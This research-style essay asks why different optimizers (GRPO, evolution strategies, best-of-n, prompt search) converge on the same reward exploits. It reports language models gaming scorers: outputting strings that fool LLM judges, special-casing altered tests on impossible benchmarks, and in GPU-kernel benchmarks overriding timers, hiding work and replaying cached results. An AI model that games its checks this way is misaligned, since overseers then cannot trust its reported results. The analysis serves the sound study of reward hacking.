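# Optimum and reachability as explanations of exploits shared by different optimizers

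## Optimizers, exploits and the two explanations

In much of machine learning, an engineer defines a score that stands for what she wants, and an optimizer searches for behaviour that scores highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but what she wanted does not improve. Quite different optimizers sometimes find the same exploit, and there are two competing explanations for this.

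OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a case that later papers keep citing. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing the circle so that it arrived just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

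The points in this game are a *proxy reward*, the score that the training procedure optimizes rather than what the designer wants. A *policy* is a rule, usually with some randomness, that turns inputs into outputs or actions; the boat's policy turns the state of the game into steering. Circling in the lagoon is an *exploit*, a behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing what the designer wanted. If J(π) is the average intended reward that a policy π earns and Ĵ(π) is its average proxy reward, the *reward maximum* is the largest value of Ĵ(π) over all policies π in the class under consideration. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this notation and also distinguishes the policies that a class contains from those that a particular search can reliably discover. Most of the dispute is about policies that are in the class but that the search cannot reliably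 discover.

According to DeepMind (2020), rewarding the boat for hitting targets "changed the optimal policy" to going in circles, which would make the lagoon loop the reward maximum. Clark and Amodei reported only that the loop scores higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. This places it above the intended behaviour but leaves open whether another policy would score higher. A boat that circled without catching fire presumably would have. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out more generally that not all known examples are optimal under the proxy, and that reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies.

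### Four kinds of optimizer

An *optimizer* here is any procedure that proposes candidates, scores them and favours those that score higher. Clark and Amodei's post covers only reinforcement learning, so the boat is an example of an exploit but not yet of a shared one. Asking whether an exploit is shared requires comparing procedures that search differently. Four such procedures matter for language models.

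An evolution strategy varies a network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. In the version described in OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), each step makes perhaps a hundred copies of the current parameters, adds a little random noise to each, lets every copy play for a while, and adds up its reward. It then moves the parameters towards the noise that scored well and discards the copies. Each copy gets only a total score, which doesn't show which of its actions earned the points. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models with billions of parameters, using just 30 noisy copies per step. Each copy answered without any randomness of its own, so all the variation came from the parameters.

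Reinforcement learning usually varies the actions instead. For language models a common version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the current model samples a group of answers, 16 of them in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report. A scorer gives answer i a reward rᵢ, and GRPO converts it into an advantage by comparison with the rest of the group:

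Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A cap limits how far a single update can move the model, and there is often a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, which measures how far the model's probability distribution has moved from the reference model's. Training keeps the changed weights and discards the sampled answers. The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward.

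Best-of-n draws n outputs from a fixed model, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). Because the model doesn't change, nothing carries over to the next question, and every output that best-of-n returns is one the model could already write. The selected outputs also stay close in distribution to the model's ordinary ones. The KL divergence between them is about log n − (n−1)/n, which is 5.9 for a thousand draws and only 10 for sixty thousand.

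Prompt search varies the instructions that a fixed model receives. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of prompts. It picks one, runs it on a small batch of tasks, and has a language model read the transcripts and the scorer's feedback and rewrite the prompt. The rewrite joins the pool if it beats its parent on the same batch, and at the end GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on a validation set. The prompt can contain an exploit even though the model's weights never change. Wahi describes a rewritten prompt that raised the rate at which a language-model judge approved a system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

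These methods overlap. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) adapted an evolutionary search designed for prompts to evolve whole strategies, and used best-of-n to fill the starting population.

### The optimum explanation and the reachability explanation

Suppose several of these optimizers end up with the same exploit. According to the *optimum explanation*, they share it because it is the reward maximum. Any strong enough optimizer reaches the maximum, so the details of its search affect only how long it takes to get there.

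This is the natural answer for a theorist who starts from the optimal policy and works backwards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) mentions two papers that take roughly this approach. Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically how the best policy for the proxy and the best policy for the true reward diverge as optimization pushes towards the edge of what is possible. Marklund and colleagues find that an agent selecting from a very large space of outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability.

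On the *reachability explanation*, optimizers share an exploit because their search makes it easy to find. Exploration determines which behaviours are tried. Parameterization, the form in which candidates are written and varied (network weights, sampled outputs, prompts), determines which behaviours can be reached in a few steps. A learner's inductive bias can make it favour some behaviours over others that would score equally well. There may be a higher-scoring exploit that none of the optimizers ever tries.

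Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, is a natural advocate of the reachability explanation. He argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not thereby become the agent's goal. Turner had earlier reasoned from the optimum himself, in work on a paper called *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. He drew on that paper in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), where he called objective maximization an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the alignment properties one would want from a transformative AI. Turner was arguing against the belief that trained agents will come to value reward for its own sake, so applying his reasoning to exploits that several optimizers share extends it, though fairly directly.

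Both explanations can be true of the same exploit. The lagoon may have offered the boat the highest reward and also been easy to find by chance, in which case the example can't show which explanation is right. More informative cases are ones where the maximum is hard to find, or where an easy exploit earns less reward than a difficult one. Skalse and colleagues mention one such case, in a widely studied simulated running task called Half-Cheetah. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found a cartwheeling behaviour there that beat all previous performance by so much that it broke the simulator. The reward maximum therefore can't explain any gaits that earlier optimizers shared on that task.

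### Whether, which and when

People who disagree about shared exploits are often answering different questions: why an optimizer exploits at all when it could do the task, why it uses one exploit rather than another, and why the exploit appears when it does in training rather than earlier or later. "Because it scores well" is at best a full answer to only the first question, though it sounds like an answer to all three.

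Skalse and colleagues prove a strong result about whether exploits exist, and it needs no theory of search. They call two reward functions hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. So a proxy that differs from the true reward nearly always allows some change of policy that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The theorem is general because it assumes nothing about the path an optimizer takes. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict which of these changes an optimizer will find, how soon, or whether it will find any.

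An experiment with language models shows how different the questions can be. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, used GRPO to train a small model on mathematics problems, with a second language model judging whether answers were correct. Some judges of this kind accept a lone "{" or the bare words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The team measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 such patterns. The original model almost never produced any of them, so the team made it produce them at low rates before training it for 300 steps.

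Whether the model exploited its judge depended on the problems. Exploits took hold in 12 of the 21 planted runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones, even though the easy runs used some of the same judges with the same weaknesses. In all 12 runs, the first exploit was the pattern with the highest *exposure*, which is how often the starting model produced the pattern multiplied by the chance that the judge accepted it. The pattern the judge accepted most often, which would earn the highest reward for a policy that only repeated one pattern, came first in only 6 of the 12. Higher exposure also went with earlier *onset*, which Lyu and colleagues defined as the first of two consecutive checks where the exploit's share of test answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points.

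That seems to count against the optimum explanation, but mainly on the question of which exploit comes first. In some runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often displaced the early winner before training ended, which is roughly what an optimum theorist would expect of a longer run. The explanation can therefore still be decent at predicting where a search finishes. It can't predict when an exploit will appear without further assumptions, because a maximum is defined over a set of policies, without reference to time. The reachability explanation does well at predicting which exploit comes first and when, but someone who holds it still has to explain why an early exploit should last once the optimizer has had time to look further.

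### What hangs on the choice

A developer who wants to know how a scorer will fail under heavy training might run best-of-n against it first, because best-of-n takes little compute. If she finds an exploit and the optimum explanation is right, the exploit depends only on the scorer, and her finding carries over to any strong optimizer, including ones not yet invented. If reachability is the right explanation, the exploit also depends on how best-of-n searches, so she can extend the finding to optimizers that search similarly but has to test the others.

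An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows the difference in practice. They trained a language model to give concise answers, with a reward equal to minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. The maximum reward is zero. If the question asks for a primary colour, "Red" gets that reward, and so do three meaningless symbols. Models trained using GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none sometimes ended up producing nonsense symbols. The evolution strategy reached a comparable average reward without a KL penalty and showed no such behaviour. The experiment covers only one reward and one model, with four runs per setting, which is too little evidence to conclude that evolution strategies are safe. But a forecast that the evolution strategy would share GRPO's exploit would have been wrong here, and knowing the maximum reward would not have corrected it, because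 the exploit and the honest answer both receive that reward.

Agreement between optimizers can also be weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests. GRPO starts with answers that a pretrained model is already likely to write, best-of-n only selects among such answers, and prompt search gives the same model different instructions. Even an evolution strategy for language models starts from the pretrained weights and takes small steps away from them. If all four find the same exploit, the reason may be that it is the reward maximum or that they all started from the same pretrained model.

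## The argument from the reward maximum, premise by premise

The optimum explanation rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Some exploit earns more proxy reward than any intended behaviour.
2. The class of policies open to the optimizer contains that exploit.
3. A strong optimizer comes close to the reward maximum.
4. Every policy close to the maximum uses that exploit.

If all four premises hold, every strong optimizer ends up using the exploit, however it searches. People seldom state the whole argument, but parts of it are common. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a search through policies for one that maximizes expected reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reason similarly about one exploit. An advanced agent may conclude that its designers were satisfied by the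 sending of the reward itself, which gives it an incentive to interfere with the sending. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks".

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premise 4 is harder to defend than premise 3, although premise 3 looks like the more obvious one to reject.

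### Premise 1: an exploit outscores the intended behaviour

The obvious support for premise 1 is the theorem on hackable rewards by Skalse and colleagues. In symbols, if J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions, the pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, when the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

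Over all stochastic policies, the theorem allows exceptions only when one reward is constant or when both rewards rank every policy the same way. The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception, but the second matters too. Wahi points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a fixed amount gives the wrong values but does no harm.

The proof is short for policies that can take the whole history into account. Suppose a pair of rewards is not hackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. A mixture of the two tosses a weighted coin at the start, then follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's average under each reward rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum. Any other policy π therefore matches the mixture at some λ = α under one reward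 and at some λ = β under the other. If α and β differed, the mixture with λ halfway between them would score higher than π under one reward and lower under the other, so the pair would be hackable. So α equals β for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies alike.

The proof is longer for policies that look only at the current state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result through gradients, the directions in which each average reward rises fastest as the policy changes. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, some small change to that policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

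The theorem proves only that a harmful improvement exists, not that an optimizer will find it. Gradients also make this distinction clear. Suppose the gradients of the proxy and the true reward are 30 degrees apart. Some small steps raise the proxy and lower the true reward, so the pair is hackable. But a small step straight along the proxy's gradient raises both, and it lowers the true reward only when the angle passes 90 degrees. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who optimized hand-built proxies and got reward hacking in five of nine settings.

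The theorem doesn't establish premise 1 either, even as a claim about what exists. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, the owner of a household robot wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned, and cares about each equally. The proxy gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores above cleaning only the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. But a robot that cleans all three rooms also gets the attic point, which is the maximum reward, so no exploit outscores the intended behaviour.

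A defender of premise 1 can point to a corollary in the same paper that extends the theorem to the policies within any small distance of the proxy's maximum. A proxy that ranks those policies differently from the true reward will therefore misrank some pair of them. This is a decent reply, though the corollary puts no lower limit on how much true reward the misranking loses. By contrast, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the policy that maximizes its repaired proxy does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy, so an imperfect proxy can have an acceptable maximum.

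The choice of policies matters as well. For nearly any finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has a safe proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of it. Their proof needed one more condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supplies and which rules out only degenerate sets. The finite result is little help with language models, which usually sample their words from a distribution. The general theorem, however, requires a set of policies with volume in policy space, and a network with far fewer parameters than possible inputs covers only a thin slice of that space. For thin infinite sets, the original paper has just two examples, one that allows a safe proxy and one that doesn't.

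So premise 1 needs evidence case by case. OpenAI's racing boat provides it, although its circling, like many other reported exploits, may not be the maximum. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a simple evolution strategy on the arcade game Q*bert. One solution stopped trying to finish the level and repeatedly jumped off the platform when an enemy was close, because the enemy would follow it down and the points for the kill were enough to win back the lost life. Another solution finished the first level and then hopped around until the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million, through a bug that the researchers couldn't explain. The other two long runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points. Baiting the enemy was a repeatable exploit that gained points, but it was almost certainly far below the maximum.

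### Premises 2 and 3: the exploit is available and the optimizer is strong

Language models satisfy premise 2 almost automatically. As Wahi notes, a model that converts its internal scores into probabilities in the usual way gives every permitted text some chance above zero, although a class can contain a policy that no practical search would find. Such a model also never gives any text a probability of exactly one, so there may be no best policy, only better and better ones. This doesn't affect the argument, because premise 3 only requires an optimizer to come close to optimal. A designer can make premise 2 false by removing an action, such as opening the file of cached answers that an agent would copy from.

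The usual objection to premise 3 is that real optimizers get stuck or run out of budget well short of the maximum. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) answers a version of this objection for agents that might rewrite their own reward function. It argues that since humans can see how such an exploit would bring in reward, there is no principled reason a future learning system couldn't. This is a fair argument that a system could find the exploit, but it doesn't show that the system will, as premise 3 requires.

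A better defence is to define "strong" as "comes close to the maximum", which makes premise 3 true by definition. The argument then covers only the real optimizers that meet this definition, and how many do depends on convergence guarantees and budgets.

### A lower bound on exploit use

Part of the argument survives without any assumption about how the optimizer searches. Let Rₙ be the most proxy reward that any run can earn without exploiting, and let Rₑ, a larger number, be the most that a run can earn by exploiting. If a policy exploits with probability p, its average proxy reward J can't be more than it would be if every run hit its ceiling:

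J ≤ p·Rₑ + (1 − p)·Rₙ

Rearranging gives

p ≥ (J − Rₙ) / (Rₑ − Rₙ).

If honest runs earn at most 0.8, exploits earn at most 1.0, and a policy averages 0.95, then p, the fraction of runs that exploit, is at least 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. The derivation doesn't depend on how the policy was produced, so the bound holds for reinforcement learning, evolution strategies, best-of-n, prompt search and any future method.

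It is easy to put the wrong number in for Rₙ, though. Imagine a set of coding tasks of which 80 percent are solvable and the rest impossible. The best honest policy averages 0.8. A policy that solves all the solvable tasks and cheats on the others averages 1.0 while cheating on only 20 percent of tasks, yet the formula with Rₙ = 0.8 would put its cheating at 100 percent. The mistake is that 0.8 is an average over tasks, not a ceiling on each run, and the policy picked the tasks on which to cheat. Applying the bound to each task separately and then averaging gives a version that is safe for mixed sets:

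p ≥ (J − average honest ceiling) / (largest gap between the two ceilings on any task)

For the selective cheat, this is 0.2/1, which is exactly right. For a policy that averages 0.95 on the same tasks, the guaranteed rate is 15 percent, not 75.

Underestimating either ceiling, Rₙ or Rₑ, also makes the bound too high. If someone later discovers an exploit worth 2.0, the bound in the original example drops from 75 percent to 12.5 percent. A cautious user would therefore estimate both ceilings on the high side.

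People who optimize low-level code can get a generous Rₙ from physics. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark for speeding up small compute-heavy programs called kernels, calculates the least time that a task could take as

t = max(W/P, Q/B),

where W is the number of operations, P the processor's peak rate, Q the number of bytes to move and B the memory bandwidth. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) turns a limit of this kind into a check on cheating, because a kernel that appears to beat the limit cannot have done all the work.

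A human expert's score is a poor substitute for Rₙ. On two of the four collections in *KernelShift*, expert code reaches only 7 to 8 percent of the hardware limit and the leading agents reach two to three times that, so an agent can beat the expert's score without cheating. The best honest result so far is no more reliable. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 agent tasks with no honest pass on record, and for 85 of them the task's own reference solution passes. If Rₙ were set to zero on those tasks, the next honest pass would be mistaken for an exploit.

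Rₙ is sometimes actually zero, as in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which alters the tests of ordinary programming tasks so that no correct program can pass. With Rₙ = 0 and a pass worth 1, the bound reduces to p ≥ J, and the pass rate is the rate of successful exploits. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on tasks from this benchmark. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7 percent), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 percent, and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 percent. The pass rate equals the exploit rate only if the tasks are truly impossible. Wahi advises treating a pass on an impossible case as an alarm and not as proof, since a badly built case or an unrelated bug in the scorer can also produce a pass.

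The two ceilings were the same for all three models, so they can't explain why one model's rate was about eight times another's. They also can't explain why models in *ImpossibleBench* cheat more often on the impossible version of a task when the original version is easier. As far as either paper reports, the models weren't trained on these tests, so neither result counts against premise 3.

The bound gives no information about scores below Rₙ. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports on language models attempting hacking exercises. They passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average, and 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating. If an honest solver could pass every exercise, these scores are far below the honest ceiling and could be reached without cheating. Something other than the reward maximum must then explain why the models cheated.

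### Premise 4: every policy near the maximum uses the same exploit

The bound applies to all exploits combined. A policy that averages 0.95 in the original example must exploit three-quarters of the time, but it could use the same exploit every time or a different one each time.

Real scorers often have several exploits that improve the same score. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) scores agents on the speed of their GPU kernels, and its checks flagged 589 submissions, 14.5 percent of the total, for seven kinds of exploit. The most common, in 259 kernels, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. Another 134 kernels overrode the functions that measured time, 100 hid work where the timer didn't record it, and 67 saved correct results during the correctness check and replayed them during the timed run.

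Singling out one exploit takes a stricter version of the bound. Let Rₑ now be what the best exploit earns, and let Rₐ be the most that anything else earns, including every other exploit. The share q of runs that use the best exploit satisfies

q ≥ (J − Rₐ) / (Rₑ − Rₐ).

Suppose the best exploit earns 1.00 and the runner-up earns 0.99. A policy that averages 0.95 could be using either one. Guaranteeing that it uses the best exploit in at least three runs out of four would require an average of at least 0.9975. "Close to the maximum" must therefore mean close relative to the gap between the top two exploits, which may be much smaller than the gap between exploits and honest work.

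Wahi gives a small numerical model, with five possible outputs, in which one can calculate all of this. A good output scores 0.80, two bad ones score 0.92 and 1.00, and the remaining two score lower. The starting model produces the 0.92 output 3.5 percent of the time and the 1.00 output 0.5 percent of the time. One optimizer can shift probability freely between outputs but is penalized for KL divergence from the starting model. At the weakest penalty Wahi tries, its average score is 0.923. Given that average, the bound guarantees that the two bad outputs make up at least 62 percent of what it produces, and the true figure is 80 percent. For the 1.00 output alone, the bound guarantees only 4 percent, and the true figure is 33 percent. The optimizer produces the 0.92 output most often, 47 percent of the time, because the starting model produced it seven times as often as the 1.00 output. Best-of-n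 with 4,096 draws on the same scorer returns the 1.00 output almost every time.

An optimum theorist can fairly reply that the two optimizers favour the same output once the pressure is high enough. If the penalty weakens by about another fifth, the 1.00 output overtakes the 0.92 output. Wahi's model also includes a scorer whose largest error favours an output that the starting model already produces half the time, and with that scorer even a much more restricted optimizer exploits the same error as the others. Premise 4 is reasonable when one exploit is clearly ahead and the pressure is heavy.

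More optimization pressure doesn't favor either of two exploits that earn the same reward, because a policy can divide its runs between them in any proportion and still be at the maximum. Such ties are common when a score has a top value. On Ghosh's impossible tasks, an agent could get full marks either by editing the tests, which the rules allowed, or by writing a special case into its program for the one altered test. All 39 of Sonnet's passes used a special case. Since both methods scored the same, something other than the score produced this uniformity. If the reward had a fixed top value, even an agent that seized control of its own reward, as Cohen and colleagues fear, would only tie with an agent that reached that value through a more modest exploit.

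A policy presented as optimal may also only tie with others. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train a language model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and length. The share of responses containing a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0 to 10.9 percent, and they argue that declining to answer is the optimal response to this proxy. But their proof compares abstaining with answering in texts that have the same average length, jargon and citations, and these earn the same reward. A long, citation-filled essay ending in "Answer: Yes" would have earned as much as one without an answer. Abstaining is strictly better only than a policy that sometimes answers briefly.

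A limit of 256 tokens per response probably contributed to this result. The proxy rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, more than fit in 256 tokens, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, so the limit cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot yet separate this effect from a learned preference for not committing.

### What counts as the same exploit

In the legal experiment, whether premise 4 is true depends on how the exploit is described. It is true if the exploit is writing long, lawyerly text, since every policy near the maximum does that, but false if the exploit is declining to answer, since not all of them do.

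The game *Montezuma's Revenge* shows the same difficulty more clearly. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a search method for games in which rewards are rare. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the best trajectory used a bug that let the player stay indefinitely in a treasure room where gems worth 1,000 points kept appearing. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a different search method that found a different bug. If the player jumps from a rope onto a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points, and since the key eventually reappears in the first room, the player can repeat this forever. Both could be described as "collecting points in an endless loop" and counted as one shared exploit, but someone fixing the game would find two separate bugs. With unlimited time, either loop can exceed any score, so there is no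 reward maximum that would favor one over the other.

It can be unclear whether a behaviour is an exploit. Some of the highest-scoring policies in the 2026 paper went back and forth between the first room and its neighbour, waiting for the key to return, instead of travelling to distant rooms for other keys. The paper treats this as a feature of the game, not a bug, because some levels require that key more than once. So the score from waiting counts towards Rₙ. A stricter designer would count it towards Rₑ, which could raise the lower bound on exploit use for the same policy from zero to a substantial value.

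A defender of premise 4 can always save it by defining "the exploit" more broadly. If the term covers anything that earns more reward than the intended behaviour without doing what the designer wanted, premise 4 follows from the lower bound for any policy close enough to the maximum. But the argument then proves only that strong optimizers find some exploit, and doesn't explain why they share a particular one. At the other extreme, if two runs must match move for move to count as sharing an exploit, hardly any optimizers share one.

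It is useful to group exploits by the repair that stops them. The seven categories in *SOL-ExecBench* are about right, because preventing agents from overriding the timer does not stop them from using cached results. An experimenter comparing optimizers should choose such categories before seeing the results, since any two optimizers will count as sharing an exploit if the label is broad enough.

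## What a strong optimizer reaches with a limited budget

Premise 3, that a strong optimizer comes close to the reward maximum, needs a definition of "strong" that doesn't make the premise true by definition. One natural option is to call an optimizer strong if it has been proven to converge, as several have.

### Guarantees without a deadline

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. Each entry estimates the future reward from taking that action in that state, and the learner corrects it a little with each new experience. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if the learner repeatedly samples every action in every state. An agent that then picks the action with the highest entry earns the maximum reward.

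That condition is a problem for the optimum explanation. A learner that keeps trying every action in every state will try the exploit too, so the theorem assumes the exploration that the explanation needs to account for. The table is also unusable for text, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10¹²⁰³ different responses of 256 tokens, and no learner will try them all even once.

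A standard genetic algorithm keeps a population of bit strings, recombines and mutates them, and selects strings for the next generation with probability proportional to their scores. Rudolph (1994) proved in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* that this algorithm never converges to the best string, whatever population it starts from. In every generation, the chance that mutation destroys all copies of the best string is at least some fixed positive amount, so the algorithm loses the string and finds it again infinitely often. If the algorithm also stores the best string found so far, it does converge.

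The proof of convergence relies on mutation having a nonzero chance of turning any string into any other. For strings of 100 bits and a 1 percent chance of flipping each bit, the chance of flipping all of them at once is 10⁻²⁰⁰, which still meets that condition. Blind guessing has the same guarantee if the guesser keeps the best guess so far. Rudolph himself concluded that the guarantee has no practical interest, since one could list all the candidates in finite time anyway, and that the practical question is how long the algorithm takes.

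Policy gradient methods are closer to how developers train language models. In the softmax version, each action a has an adjustable number θ(a), called a logit, and the policy chooses a with probability proportional to exp θ(a). Training moves the logits in the direction that increases average reward fastest. The review *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports a proof by Agarwal and colleagues that this method converges to the optimal policy, but also reports that convergence can be very slow.

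The bad news comes from Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. They constructed decision problems with at most three actions per state, a starting policy that treats all actions equally, and exact gradients, so neither bad luck nor a poor start is to blame. The number of updates needed to come within 0.07 of the best average value still grows at least as fast as

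|S| to the power 2^(c/(1−γ)),

where |S| is the number of states, c is a constant, and 1/(1−γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter. The states form a chain, and each one takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the next in this sequence takes 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion.

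A variant called natural policy gradient needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)²ε) updates to come within ε of the maximum, however many states there are. With γ = 0.97 and ε = 0.07, that is about 16,000 updates. Li and colleagues built a worst case, and plain policy gradient may be much faster on ordinary tasks. But two optimizers that converge to the same maximum can differ so much in speed that only one gets close to it in practice.

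### Strength depends on the scorer

Perhaps a strong optimizer is one that reaches high scores quickly. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, limits how general such strength can be. It shows that any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well after the same number of tests, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. If all assignments are equally likely, the scores seen so far give no information about untested candidates. For example, 50 tests then have a 5 percent chance of finding the single best of 1,000 candidates, whatever order the searcher tests them in.

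Optimizers can differ in how well they do in practice because real scorers are nothing like a random draw from all possible assignments of scores to candidates. For instance, similar programs tend to get similar test results. An optimizer beats blind guessing when the way it moves from one candidate to the next fits such regularities, so its strength depends on the type of scorer.

This suggests a definition that isn't circular. Call an optimizer strong if, within a stated budget, it has reached high scores on a stated collection of scorers that excludes the one in dispute. Premise 3 then becomes a prediction, which could be false, that the optimizer will do as well on the disputed scorer. But the definition creates a problem for the optimum explanation, because two optimizers may both be strong on the same collection due to similar biases, and those biases could also be why they find the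 same exploit.

### How many draws best-of-n needs

The effect of a budget is easiest to calculate for best-of-n. If the model produces an exploit with probability p, all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of drawing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 1/p draws, the chance is about 63 percent for a rare exploit, and with three times as many it is about 95 percent. Suppose a model has four possible behaviours:

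| Behaviour | Proxy reward | Starting probability | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Common exploit | 0.9 | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| Rare exploit | 1.0 | one in a billion | about 3 billion |
| Failure | 0 | the rest, about 0.099 | 29 |

Best-of-n with 10,000 draws returns the common exploit almost every time and the rare one in about one of every 100,000 runs. With 10 million draws, it returns the rare exploit in only 1 percent of runs. Someone who tested budgets across this thousandfold range would see only the common exploit and could easily mistake it for the reward maximum.

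Best-of-n selection depends only on how the rewards rank, so these results would be the same whether the rare exploit had a reward of 0.901 or 1,000.

### Selection when every behaviour can grow

Training, unlike best-of-n, changes the probabilities as it goes. A simple model of this is a very large population in which every individual shows one behaviour and leaves copies at a rate equal to its reward. If Nᵢ individuals show behaviour i, then dNᵢ/dt = rᵢNᵢ. The whole population grows at the average rate J = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of behaviour j. The share of behaviour i therefore changes according to

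dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − J).

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. Behaviours with above-average reward gain share and the others lose it. Because each Nᵢ grows exponentially, the solution is

pᵢ(t) = pᵢ(0)·exp(rᵢt) / Σⱼ pⱼ(0)·exp(rⱼt).

Natural policy gradient also follows the replicator equation. Under the plain gradient, the logit θᵢ changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − J). The natural gradient measures step size by the change in the probabilities rather than the logits. For a softmax policy, this cancels the factor pᵢ, so the logit changes at the rate rᵢ − J, which gives the replicator equation. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, used this connection to design a training method for neural networks that leaves out the gradient through the softmax.

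The starting probability pᵢ(0) stands for reachability in this solution, and the exponential stands for reward. A better behaviour b overtakes a worse one a at

t = ln(pₐ(0)/p_b(0)) / (r_b − rₐ).

In the example, the common exploit overtakes the intended behaviour at t = 10·ln 900 ≈ 68, and the rare exploit overtakes the common one at t = 10·ln 1,000,000 ≈ 138. Between those times, the common exploit peaks at 94 percent of the population, at t ≈ 103. A developer who stopped training at t = 100 would find the model using the common exploit almost always, and one who stopped at t = 200 would find it using the rare exploit 99.8 percent of the time.

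This result supports the optimum explanation fairly well. The rare exploit started a million times less likely than the common one, yet it took the lead in only twice the time the common exploit needed to pass the intended behaviour. The delay was this short because it depends on the logarithm of the starting probabilities. The reward gap matters much more. If the rare exploit earned 0.91 instead of 1.0, it would overtake the common one only at t ≈ 1,380.

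A KL penalty can stop this process partway, however much computing power is available. In Wahi's numerical model, the same formula gives the mixture where the KL-penalized optimizer settles, with t replaced by 1 divided by the penalty strength. A penalty of strength 0.01 corresponds to t = 100, so training would settle at 94 percent common exploit. This mixture maximizes the penalized reward, but that maximum depends on the starting model as well as the scorer.

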